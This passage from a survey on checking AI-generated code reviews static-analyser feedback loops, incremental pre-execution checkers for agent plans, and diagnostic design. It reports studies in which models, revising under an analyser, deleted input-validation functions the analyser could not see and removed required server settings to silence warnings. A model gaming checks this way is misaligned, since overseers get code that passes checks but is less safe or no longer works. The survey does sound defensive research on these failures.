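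The statement covers 38 studies from a search that ended on 29 May 2026. One person selected them, and when three of the survey's authors later repeated the search, they found 11 relevant works that it had left out. The 38 studies also do not include LACUNA and TACIT, the two systems that check generated Scala code. These omissions matter less than whether checking each piece of code as the agent writes it, as LACUNA does, provides the missing guarantee.

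For permissions, checking each piece of code separately is enough. If no piece can use the network, then no sequence of those pieces can, regardless of their number or order. The compiler can therefore check each piece before it runs, without knowing what the agent will write later. This guarantee is sound under LACUNA's assumptions.

Rules about order require more, because two harmless pieces can break a rule together. One piece may draft an e-mail, and the next may send it without a review. A checker could handle this by remembering the automaton's state between pieces:

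1. After a piece has run, record the state that the automaton has reached, such as "unreviewed".
2. When the agent submits the next piece, search all of its paths, starting from the recorded state.
3. Run the piece only if none of these paths leads to a violation.

If every piece passes, the whole run never breaks the rule. Dantas and colleagues propose research on similar incremental checks. They also suggest verifying templates in advance, so that a plan would only need to be checked for whether it fits a verified template.

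A typed interface can enforce some rules about order without any record. Suppose generated code can send e-mails only through these functions:

```scala
def review(draft: String): Reviewed
def send(email: Reviewed): Unit
```

If `review` is the only way to create a value of type `Reviewed`, code in any piece that tries to send an unreviewed draft doesn't compile. Safe mode would prevent the generator from relabeling ordinary text as `Reviewed`. The types wouldn't prevent the code from sending the same approved e-mail twice, and someone has to verify that `review` actually asks a person.

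Neither approach can guarantee that the agent will be able to finish. In the earlier example of the changed flight, the checker would accept the piece that cancels the old booking, because it breaks no rule, and then reject the piece that pays for the new flight without approval. The checker could not have found the problem when it checked the first piece, because the second didn't exist yet.

The survey's statement therefore remains correct for complete plans, because it defines checking before execution as requiring the entire plan before the first action. But it is too pessimistic about prohibitions, since a checker can enforce many of them one piece of the plan at a time. If an early step is irreversible and depends on later ones, the agent should have to submit all of those steps together.

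## Return analyser warnings to the model and let it revise

An agent can use pattern-matching analysers without the preparation that typed interfaces, contracts and workflow graphs need. But these analysers give no guarantee, so their value in a feedback loop depends on whether their warnings lead the model to write better programs.

### What Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL inspect

Suppose a model splits the earlier `preview` function in two:

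```python
def build(filename):
    return "head -n 5 " + filename

def preview(filename):
    result = subprocess.run(build(filename), shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

Bandit, which handles only Python, turns the program into a syntax tree with a node for each call, assignment and expression. It runs a set of small checks on the nodes, one of which detects calls that start a shell. Semgrep compares the source code with rules that resemble code, with gaps for the parts that may vary. Both tools can flag the call in `preview` without working out where the text comes from.

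CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace data from one function to another, in this case from `filename` through `build` to the shell. So in principle, it can distinguish a file name that a user types from one that comes from a fixed list.

Tracing data takes time. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) timed Semgrep and CodeQL on the same test programs and counted the dangerous data flows they found:

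| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark, time | 27 s | 66 s |
| First benchmark, flows found | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| JavaScript benchmark, time | 34 s | 134 s |
| JavaScript benchmark, flows found | 5 of 117 | 85 of 117 |

CodeQL is slower still on whole projects. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026), it took a median of 144 seconds to build the database and 70 seconds to analyse it, while the other tools took 16 to 63 seconds in total. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) measured 187 to 208 seconds for CodeQL on six projects, against 30 to 40 seconds for SonarQube, another widely used analyser. For Semgrep, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports a median of about 30 seconds on recent C and C++ code, with the processor busy for only about 5 of those seconds.

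A loop that runs the analyser several times per program therefore needs something like Bandit or Semgrep. CodeQL is better suited to a single scan at the end, which also checks the code with a tool that didn't guide the revisions.

### Revise the finished program

In the simplest loop, the model finishes the program, the analyser checks it, and the report goes back to the model. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) adds a planning step and calls the result Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP). The model reads the report from the analyser, Bandit, and proposes several fixes. It then works through the proposals one at a time, revising the program up to a fixed number of times for each. The loop stops as soon as Bandit reports no problems.

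They tested this on 470 Python tasks taken from questions on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The table gives the share of GPT-4's programs that still had a finding:

| | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model asked to find and fix problems by itself | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Model given the Bandit report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

The report made a large difference by Bandit's count but hardly helped by CodeQL's, since the model did almost as well when it looked for problems itself. CodeQL's count is more informative because Bandit had guided the revisions. The experiment also didn't test whether the revised programs still worked, and Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledge that a security fix may break a program.

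Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, used the same tasks with GPT-4o and also tested whether the code worked. They combined Bandit with Pylint, which looks for errors and poor style, and inserted each finding into the code just above the line it refers to. They scored every version, deducting 10 to 30 points for each security finding, depending on its severity, and 3 for any other finding. A program that fails its tests scores minus infinity. The loop keeps a revision only if its score is at least as high as the previous version's.

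Within ten rounds, the share of programs with a security finding fell from about 44% to between 13% and 15%, and the share that passed the tests rose from about 37% to 47%. The model also received the test errors, which probably caused part of the rise in the pass rate.

One of the paper's own examples shows why the tests matter. The task is to count the rows in a database table, and Bandit objects that the program builds its query from pieces of text. The model's revised version contains this line:

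```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder that keeps hostile input from changing the query. A placeholder can stand only for a value, such as a customer's name, not for a table, so the database rejects the query. The function catches the error, and the caller never gets a count. Blyth and colleagues present this as a successful fix for the analyser's warning. In the FDSP paper, GPT-4 had pointed out the restriction for the same task and suggested a list of permitted table names instead.

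The scoring also counts a revision as an improvement if it introduces a minor security flaw (10 points) but removes four style remarks (12 points). This could happen in practice, since about 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the version before them. Comparing security findings first, and using style only to break ties, would prevent it.

Sending one finding at a time also seems unnecessary. Blyth and colleagues tried sending one, two, three, five and all findings per round. With one at a time, 32.6% of the programs still had style problems at the end, compared with 11% to 18% for the other settings. The number of findings per round made little difference for security.

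Other analysers can be used in the same loop. One workflow returned SonarQube's findings on security, quality and maintainability to the model for up to five rounds. On 50 programming tasks, 94% of the runs ended with no findings, after an average of 1.34 revisions. SonarQube was also used to check the final code, so this figure doesn't show that the programs were secure or worked correctly.

### Interrupt generation at the flagged line

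A loop that waits for the finished program may have to rewrite all of it because of one bad line near the top. Lunghi and colleagues instead run Semgrep while the model is still writing. Their method called Steering works as follows:

1. Each time the model completes a line, Semgrep examines the code so far, provided that it is valid Python.
2. If Semgrep reports a finding, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
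3. The system adds the finding to the end of the user's message, with the rule, the type of weakness, Semgrep's explanation and a recommended fix.
4. The model continues from the code that remains.
5. If the same finding appears again in the next round, the system deletes the whole program and the model starts again from the first line.

The system allows at most five of these rollbacks, and each message includes at most two findings. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommended fix for each rule before the experiment. The prompt instructs the model to follow a recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

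The original five-line `preview` function shows why step 5 is needed. Semgrep flags line 4, which starts the shell, but line 3 has already built the command as a single string. After the first rollback, line 3 is still there, and the easiest way to use its string is to pass it to a shell again. Once the system also deletes line 3, the model can write the command as a list instead.

A second method, Comment, puts the warning into the program itself. The model describes each block of code in a short comment before writing it. When Semgrep flags a line, the system goes back to the last such comment before that line and adds another that begins "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's explanation. The model then writes the block again. Comment doesn't supply a recommended fix.

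Both methods work with models that run on someone else's servers, because they change only the model's input. But the provider has to let users submit a partly written answer for the model to continue.

### Seven strategies compared

Lunghi and colleagues compared Steering and Comment with five alternatives:

- an unguided baseline, in which the model writes the program once
- Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own program without an analyser
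- FDSP with Bandit
- FDSP with Semgrep
- PromSec, in which a neural network alters a graph of the program and the model rewrites the code to match. Bandit scores the versions, but the model never receives its report.

Every strategy ran for at most five rounds. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The last two ran on outside servers and can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers ran each of their experiments three times and averaged the results.

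The three Python benchmarks differ in how well the analysers' warnings fit the tasks. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because models' solutions tend to trigger warnings. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks whose solutions rarely trigger any, even though many of the solutions are insecure. BaxBench tasks involve writing complete web servers, and the researchers used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file. The most common warning on those tasks is about a network setting that the task requires.

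Of the independent security checks described earlier, the prepared tests belong to SecEvalPlus, the live attacks to BaxBench and the language-model judge to RiskyPy. The main measure was the combined rate, the share of tasks whose program both works and is secure. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash achieved these combined rates:

| Strategy | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 52.5% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
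| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2% | 31.2% | 2.4% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 29.3% | 38.1% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 34.3% | 38.9% |
| Steering | 64.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% |

Only FDSP with Bandit, Steering and Self-Refine made statistically significant gains, all on RiskyPy. On BaxBench, both versions of FDSP and Steering did significantly worse than no guidance, mostly because the model acted on the unsuitable finding and made the servers unreachable. On SecEvalPlus, the analysers found too little to make much difference.

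Even on RiskyPy, the guidance reduced the share of programs that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%, while raising the share that the judge considered secure from 54.3% to 77.6%. A loop that measured only security would have overstated the benefit.

Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any strategy on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, the 14B model's rate was 31.5% without guidance. Self-Refine and Comment matched that rate, and every other strategy lowered it. The 72B model's rate rose from 34.7% to 35.2% with Comment and fell with every other strategy. Some of the drops were large, such as the 14B model's fall to 1.4% with PromSec. Size alone doesn't seem to determine which models benefit, since the 72B model has five times as many parameters as the 14B model and didn't gain significantly either. But the DeepSeek model is also newer and from a different developer, so the study can't show which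 factor made the difference.

The RiskyPy verdicts are uncertain as well. Two software engineers examined the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, so it was about as reliable as a single engineer, but whether a program was secure was often a matter of opinion.

Two further results suggest that the analyser was not responsible for the whole gain. Self-Refine did almost as well as Steering without any analyser. Steering's recommended fixes came from another strong model, while Comment, which passed on only Semgrep's own explanation, scored lower on RiskyPy than no guidance. The two methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the recommendations caused the difference in scores, but a team that copies Steering should include them.

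### What an additional good program costs

The three successful strategies had similar combined rates but very different costs. On RiskyPy, the unguided DeepSeek model wrote an average of 445 tokens per program. Steering used 1.7 times as many, FDSP with Bandit 9.8 times and Self-Refine 18.3 times. Dividing the extra tokens per task by the gain in the combined rate gives the cost of each additional program that is both working and secure:

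| | Extra tokens per task | Gain | Extra tokens per additional good program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 445 × 0.7 ≈ 312 | 11.9 points | 312 / 0.119 ≈ 2,600 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 445 × 8.8 ≈ 3,916 | 13.7 points | 3,916 / 0.137 ≈ 28,600 |
| Self-Refine | 445 × 17.3 ≈ 7,699 | 11.0 points | 7,699 / 0.110 ≈ 70,000 |

By this measure, FDSP uses about eleven times as many tokens as Steering. Its 1.8-point advantage is little more than one of the 73 tasks and could be due to chance. If the advantage is real, each additional good program takes about 200,000 tokens.

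These figures count the tokens the model writes, including those the system later deletes, but not the tokens the model reads. Lunghi and colleagues expect that including the tokens read would make strategies that revise finished programs look even less efficient, because each round sends the code to the model again.

Measured in time, the ranking of Steering and FDSP is reversed. The unguided model needed only 2.0 seconds per program:

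| | Time per program | Extra time per additional good program |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 2.0 × 9.6 ≈ 19 s | about 145 s |
| FDSP with Bandit | 2.0 × 8.0 = 16 s | about 102 s |
| Self-Refine | 2.0 × 18.0 = 36 s | about 309 s |

Steering loses its advantage because it runs Semgrep after every line and sends a new request after every rollback. These delays outweigh the time saved by writing fewer tokens when the model is fast, but matter much less when it is slow. Qwen2.5-72B took 20.2 seconds per RiskyPy program without guidance, about 34 with Steering and about 160 with FDSP. The measurements also depend on how busy the servers were, so small differences mean little.

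Steering therefore makes sense if tokens are expensive or the model is slow. If the model is fast and cheap, it is simpler to let it finish the program and then return the report, which may even be quicker.

### When revision makes code worse

More rounds of revision don't necessarily make code safer. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) report a frequently cited 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of "improvements". They started with ten C and Java programs that analysers and experts had found to be free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four types of prompt, producing 400 versions. The prompts asked for more speed, new features, better security or simply better code.

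The model received its previous version and one of these general requests, but no findings. The researchers used three analysers and manual review after each round only to count the vulnerabilities. Their experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model keeps changing code without specific feedback. It did not test a loop that gives the model a rule and a line.

The 37.6% figure is hard to interpret. It appears in the abstract, but the body of the paper doesn't show how it was calculated, and it can't be an increase over the original programs because those had no known vulnerabilities. The body gives averages of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 of the 387 vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for requests for better security. In one case, a request for speed led the model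 to remove a memory function's bounds checks in the first round.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline and tested whether an analyser could stop it. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The researchers then rejected every revision that added an analyser warning. The model could still delete a function that validates input, because the analyser has rules for dangerous code but often none for missing protection. In a language model's review of the final versions, 20.8% of programs had such hidden damage with the analyser, compared with 12.5% without it.

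Their remedy is to identify the program's protective parts, such as input validation and permission checks, before each revision and reject any version that removes or weakens them. Together with function tests and a limit on the size of each change, this reduced the share with hidden damage to 2.1%. A simpler precaution is to ask the model only to repair a specific finding, never to improve the code in general. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) observes that reports with a precise location tend to produce small, local repairs, while vague ones lead to changes across several files, and later rounds are then spent undoing the side effects.

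### How many revisions to allow

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran several existing repair loops for up to ten revisions with three inexpensive models. The table shows, for four of the loops, how much each revision raised the share of completed tasks relative to the revision before it:

| Loop | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
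| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first three or four revisions brought most of the gain, and almost nothing changed after the fifth to seventh. How the gains tapered off depended more on the loop than on the model, so a team should measure its own loop instead of copying another team's revision limit.

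These loops fed back compiler errors and failed tests, not security findings, but the studies with analysers show much the same pattern. Blyth and colleagues found that many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth round, and most of FDSP's successful repairs came in the first. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system that edits code on instruction, stops after three rounds. This limit is based partly on earlier research in which further rounds sometimes made the results worse, because the model fitted its code too closely to the tests.

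A limit of three revisions therefore seems a reasonable start for most loops. Shukla and colleagues recommend the same maximum before a person reviews the code, although their evidence comes from revisions made without analyser findings. If more attempts are possible, trying different solutions may work better than continuing to correct the same one. When Alrashedy and colleagues limited FDSP to one proposed solution, Bandit still flagged 10.0% of the programs. It flagged 9.5% with several solutions but only one try at each, and 7.4% with the full method. The full method's advantage over each limited version is only about ten programs, so this is weak evidence.

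A loop should also stop early if the model starts repeating itself, for example by replacing one flagged function with another and then changing it back. Steering stops if the next round would have the same prompt and code as an earlier one, since a model that always chooses its most likely next token would usually give the same answer again. A loop for finished programs can detect repeats by storing every version with its findings. If a version comes back, the loop can try another proposed solution, start from an empty file or give up.

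### Which version to return, and what to do when the budget runs out

The last version isn't always the best one. Published systems handle this, and the end of the budget, in different ways:

| System | Limit | Version it returns | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP, original algorithm | A fixed number of tries per proposed solution | The first without a Bandit finding | Returns a program anyway |
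| Blyth and colleagues | 10 rounds | The one with the best score | Returns the best one so far |
| Steering | 5 rollbacks | The first that Semgrep accepts to the last line | Finishes the program with Semgrep switched off |
| Chen and colleagues | A fixed number of tries per requested change | The last that passed all checks | Keeps the code as it was before the change |
| LACUNA | 2 revisions by default | The first that compiles | Raises an error and runs nothing |

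When Lunghi and colleagues rebuilt FDSP, they returned the version of the code with the fewest findings instead of the last one. They had to exclude versions that weren't valid Python, because an analyser reports nothing about code it can't parse. Valid code that no longer does its job can also have a clean report, so the loop should first discard versions that fail the functional tests, then return the one with the fewest findings. These tests run the program, possibly with the flagged line still in it, so they need an isolated environment.

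Steering's way of handling an exhausted budget suits an experiment, since the researchers needed a complete program to evaluate for every task. In a check before execution, it would defeat the purpose by letting a program run with a known problem. Keeping the previous version works only if that version was acceptable. For a new program with a serious finding, the loop should run nothing and pass the best version to a person, with the remaining findings and a list of what the model has tried. The person can approve the program if the finding is a false alarm. If the task itself requires something unsafe, someone has to change the task.

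## Grade the findings and say what to change

A generator usually has only the diagnostic to work from, so the message's content and grade affect what it changes and what it leaves alone. A person who takes over after the last revision can also look up the rule or ask a colleague.

### What a usable diagnostic contains

| Part | What the generator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Rule | Identify the kind of problem, and recognize it if it returns in a later round |
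| Place | Change the faulty lines and leave the rest alone |
| Severity | Decide what to fix first |
| Reason | Remove the danger rather than just the flagged words |
| Witness trace | Find the line that needs changing if it isn't the flagged one |
| Suggested change | Use a known safe alternative instead of guessing |

Take the version of `preview` with two functions, in which `build` assembles the command and `preview` passes it to a shell. A poor message about it might be:

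```
preview.py: WARNING: possible injection
```

The generator can't tell from this which line is at fault or what an attacker could inject. It might delete semicolons from the file name, which leaves other ways of starting a command. A better message (again with illustrative wording) would be:

```
rule:         subprocess-shell-true (OS command injection)
place:        preview.py, function preview, argument shell=True
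severity:     ERROR; the program cannot run until this is resolved
reason:       The shell runs any command that follows a semicolon
              in the file name.
trace:        filename -> build() appends it to "head -n 5 "
              -> subprocess.run() passes the text to a shell
suggestion:   Let build() return ["head", "-n", "5", "--", filename]
              and remove shell=True.
```

The trace is useful because the repair involves both functions. If the generator only removed `shell=True`, Python on Linux would look for a program called `head -n 5 notes.txt`, and the preview would fail. CodeQL can supply this trace, but a simple pattern rule can't.

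Some evidence suggests that precise messages help. When agents in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) had access to a compiler, they made 75% fewer syntax errors and 87% fewer references to undefined names. The compiler's messages for both kinds of error clearly identified the line and the fault. The smallest improvement, 35.7%, was in a category where the messages may have been ambiguous, according to the paper.

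Feedback for the model may need a different format from the one people use. Compilers often print a line of code with a marker under the faulty word. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) describes a system that instead gives the model the faulty line, the faulty word and the message with its notes as separate items. The system sends all errors of this kind together, because the repair may belong somewhere other than where the compiler flagged the error.

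A longer or friendlier explanation isn't necessarily better. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) cautions that programmers may like a fluent explanation of an error and still not repair their code any better. The same could be true of models, so diagnostics should be judged by the revised program.

### Finding a flaw and fixing one

A diagnostic would add little if the model could find the flaw by itself. Dolcetti and colleagues tested finding and fixing separately with their four open models. They first asked each model whether a C program contained a particular type of vulnerability. Infer had correctly reported 25 such pairs of program and vulnerability type. In the repair test, they gave each model Infer's findings, including the false alarms, with the type, severity, description and line of each.

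| Model | Flaws detected without help | Findings removed when told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 23 of 25 | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 of 25 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 25 | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 of 25 | 89% |

Gemma's 23 detections are worth little, because it answered "yes" to most questions and was right only about 30% of the time. Llama 3 70B missed 20 of the 25 flaws but removed 39 of the 44 findings once it had the details.

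Overall, the models removed about 77% of the findings. Infer was also used to check the repairs, so this figure doesn't measure how many programs were safe and still worked. It could also understate the models' success, because Dolcetti and colleagues inspected the 39 remaining findings and considered only one real. At most 20 of the 39 could have been false alarms from the start (five for each of four models), so in at least 18 cases the model had apparently repaired a real flaw that Infer still reported.

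The four models came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are probably better at finding flaws. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, for example, gained almost as much on RiskyPy from criticizing its own programs as from Semgrep's findings. A diagnostic may therefore help a strong model less, although it can still save the many tokens that self-criticism takes.

### Three ways to grade

Levels such as ERROR and WARNING let the generator start with the worst problem, but their meaning varies by tool. Semgrep's levels express severity, while Infer's express confidence, so a top-level Infer finding may describe a minor bug, and a lower-level one may describe a disastrous bug if it is real. Bandit avoids this confusion by giving each finding separate severity and confidence ratings. These levels don't determine whether the program may run, since one company may block every warning and another may ignore them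 all.

A numerical score lets the loop compare two versions of a program and keep the higher-scoring one. The score is less useful to the generator, because a score of 70 doesn't show which line to change or what is wrong with it. The generator may also raise the score without making the program safer.

Adding findings into one score also hides important differences. In Blyth and colleagues' scoring system, a program with one severe security flaw loses as many points as a program with ten style remarks, so no score threshold can block the first and accept the second.

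The third option is to tie each level to a consequence, such as blocking the program, giving a warning or asking a person. The consequence makes clear whether the generator must change the program, may leave it as it is, or should explain the problem to someone. Odersky and colleagues describe the simplest case, TACIT, which runs only code that compiles.

Consequences require more preparation, because someone has to choose them for each rule and setting. A missing time limit may be harmless in a private script but could let an attacker paralyse a public server. For checkers that raise false alarms, a reasonable starting point is to combine harm and confidence:

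| | Finding is probably real | Finding may well be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm possible | Block | Block until a person decides |
| Only minor harm possible | Warn | Record it |

The strictest consequence of any single finding should then apply to the whole program, even if there are few others. A score can still help to choose between versions with the same strictest consequence.

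### Score a plan and its parts

A checker's score is more useful to the generator if the checker also identifies which parts of the output are responsible for it. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker for plans that a language model writes as workflow graphs. Each node is a tool call with a description of the step, and the edges are the dependencies between steps. In one of the paper's examples, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart, and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Each step looks plausible by itself, so the mistake is visible only in the connections between them.

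The checker is a graph neural network, a neural network that combines information from connected nodes. It produces three kinds of number between 0 and 1:

- a score for the whole plan
- a risk for each node, which estimates how likely the step is to use the wrong tool
- a risk for each edge, which estimates how likely the connection is to be unreliable, for instance because a step is missing.

To train it, Hao and colleagues took correct plans and damaged them. They replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted steps, or merged several steps into one. Each change *o* has a cost η(*o*), and the network learns to give the damaged plan the score

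y = exp(−c / τ), where c is the sum of all η(*o*) and τ is a constant.

An undamaged plan has c = 0, so its score y is 1. If τ is 1, one change that adds 1.2 to c gives a score of about 0.30, and so do three changes that add 0.4 each. The score alone doesn't show whether a plan has one large mistake or three small ones, but the node and edge risks do.

The cost also doesn't measure harm. A wrong tool gets a lower cost the better it fits the description of the step, so replacing "archive the e-mail" with "delete the e-mail" could count as minor damage.

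If a new plan's score is below a threshold, the language model receives the plan, the score, the riskiest nodes and edges, and up to three alternative tools for each. It can leave the plan alone or make up to three edits, each of which replaces a tool or inserts a step. The system keeps the edited plan only if it scores higher than the original.

The table shows how many of GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan when the model wrote each plan in one go. VeriPlan is an earlier method, which Hao and colleagues set up to check whether each tool can connect to the next. Every method had one revision.

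| Tasks | First plan | Model revises by itself | VeriPlan | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Daily life | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool (a larger set of tools) | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

GNNVerifier improved the plans in all four areas, while revision without specific feedback made them worse. But on UltraTool, the much simpler connection check did almost as well. With two other ways of writing the first plan, GNNVerifier's gains ranged from 0.2 to 31 percentage points.

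All three kinds of number seem necessary. On the tasks with AI models, the result fell from 43.8% to 35.6% without the score for the whole plan, and to 34.8% without either the node risks or the edge risks. Almost all of the gain over the first plan disappeared. The researchers also removed the related instructions from the prompt, which may explain part of the loss.

These results concern plan quality, not safety. A learned checker can give a high score to a plan that skips a required review, so checking that the review always happens still requires a search over all paths. GNNVerifier is better suited to mistakes that are hard to express as rules, such as choosing a tool that doesn't quite fit the request.

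### Which findings lead to good repairs

For ordinary programs, the result depends on the kind of change that a finding calls for. Lunghi and colleagues examined every case in which a Semgrep rule interrupted a model under Steering, and compared the final program with the unguided one for the same task. They counted a case as solved if an insecure program became secure and still worked, and as broken if a working program stopped working. The table gives the share of solved cases minus the share of broken ones, in percentage points, with the number of cases in parentheses:

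| What the rule flags | Severity | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | ERROR | −6.1 (33) | +3.0 (99) | +28.3 (99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | WARNING | −31.6 (19) | −33.3 (63) | +63.6 (33) |
| `pickle`, which can run code while it loads data | WARNING | −50.0 (6) | −21.4 (14) | +41.7 (12) |
| A command that goes through a shell | ERROR | −27.8 (18) | −4.2 (48) | −2.2 (45) |
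| A request to a web address computed at run time | WARNING | no cases | no cases | −4.1 (73) |
| A server that accepts connections from outside | WARNING | −25.9 (27) | −15.9 (82) | −23.1 (78) |

The XML rule requires only a local change, replacing the parser with a safer one. It is the only rule with a positive result for two models, although Qwen 72B solved just nine cases and broke six. Removing `eval` or `pickle` usually means restructuring the surrounding code, and only DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, gained from those findings. The shell rule often requires restructuring too, as in the two-function `preview`, and it helped none of the models.

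Severity didn't predict whether a flaw was successfully repaired. The XML and shell rules are both classified as ERROR but had very different results, and so did the WARNING rules for `eval` and for servers. The evidence is limited, since only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model. But severity describes how much harm a flaw could do, and there is no obvious reason why more harmful flaws should be easier or harder to repair.

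The table probably makes the guidance look better than it was, because it leaves out much of the damage that false alarms cause. If the unguided program was already secure, the researchers classified the case as "did nothing", even if the guidance then broke the program. With DeepSeek, about 45 fewer BaxBench servers worked under Steering than without it, over three runs. Yet the table lists only 32 DeepSeek cases as broken across all three benchmarks combined.

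Lunghi and colleagues recommend sending the generator only rules with a local, unambiguous fix. This makes sense for feedback, but a finding that the generator can't fix may still have to block the program. For example, a shell command built from a user's input is dangerous whether or not the model can rewrite it. The loop could send the XML finding to any model, the `eval` finding only to a strong one, and the shell finding to a person if the first repair fails.

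### When the model obeys a wrong finding

The last rule in the table contradicts the task. The BaxBench tasks require a server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets it accept connections from outside its container (the isolated environment it runs in). Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a server to strangers. The rule interrupted the model in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked, and in 79 of them the model removed the required setting.

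Two of the three models never kept the setting, although they were prompted to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call it overcompliance when a model follows a finding that contradicts the task and the program stops doing its job. A typical revised server accepted connections only from inside its own container. A quick test from inside the container would still succeed, so the failure might appear only after deployment.

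Human programmers tend to make the opposite mistake. After too many false alarms they ignore the analyser, which at least leaves working code intact.

However, models don't obey every unsuitable finding. DeepSeek kept the flagged request to a computed web address in 53.4% of cases, and many of those tasks explicitly asked for such a request. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models also often dispute false alarms when they audit code instead of writing it. Liu and Gao gave models C and C++ functions with analyser notes, some of them fabricated. Notes that falsely reported a missing safety check never significantly reduced the models' accuracy, and the models often looked for the check and found it.

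The difference may arise because the code itself shows that such a note is wrong, whereas Semgrep's finding about the server describes the code correctly, and only the task shows that the setting is necessary. An auditor also just has to give a verdict, while a generator that receives a finding is expected to change something.

### Filter the finding or let the generator contest it

Since the instruction in the prompt didn't work, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing conflicting findings before they reach the model. For the BaxBench servers, a person could add an exception that lists the rule, the file and the requirement behind it. The exception should be as narrow as possible, because the same setting would be a real mistake on a server that only local programs should use.

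Such a list covers only conflicts that someone has foreseen. A language model could look for others, but it may be unreliable. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial code, found that how well models recognized false alarms varied with the type of bug. When every method failed, the function with the warning averaged about 96 lines longer than usual.

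Lunghi and colleagues also suggest letting the generator contest a finding. It would have to either fix the problem or explain, with reference to the specification, why the program needs the flagged behavior. A response might look like this:

```
finding:   avoid_app_run_with_bad_host, app.py
response:  contest
reason:    The server must accept connections from outside its container.
evidence:  Specification: "The server listens on 0.0.0.0."
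```

GNNVerifier has a weaker version of this option. The model may leave a risky step unchanged without giving a reason, so nobody can check whether the decision was sensible.

### Who should judge the reason

The generator should not judge its own reasons, because a model can write a convincing argument for a wrong conclusion. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a warning about a real bug in an Android driver. The code rejects any number above 16, then uses the number to limit a loop that writes to a list with 16 entries. The number has 64 bits and may be negative, so −(2³² − 17) passes the check. When the program shortens that value to 32 bits, it becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. Someone who overlooks the conversion could argue convincingly that the check makes the loop safe and the warning is a false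 alarm. An earlier filter based on a language model and human reviewers both missed the bug.

The researchers compared ways of dismissing warnings on 200 real cases, made up of 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the bugs, depending on the method. Their own system, EVIDENT, uses the same model but leaves the decision to an analyser, and it dismissed 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs.

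The methods that left the decision to GPT-5.5 were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they dismissed more false alarms. Accuracy gives a missed bug the same weight as an unnecessary warning, so this total also hides the most important difference.

In EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that sets up the relevant part of the driver. The analyser then considers every possible input value. The system dismisses the warning only if the analyser rules out the error, and keeps it if the analysis is inconclusive. The model could still hide the bug by restricting the input to numbers from 0 to 16, so EVIDENT checks for such restrictions. It also checks whether the program covers the suspicious value's route as reported in the original warning. These checks catch common mistakes, but they don't prove that the program preserves every dangerous case.

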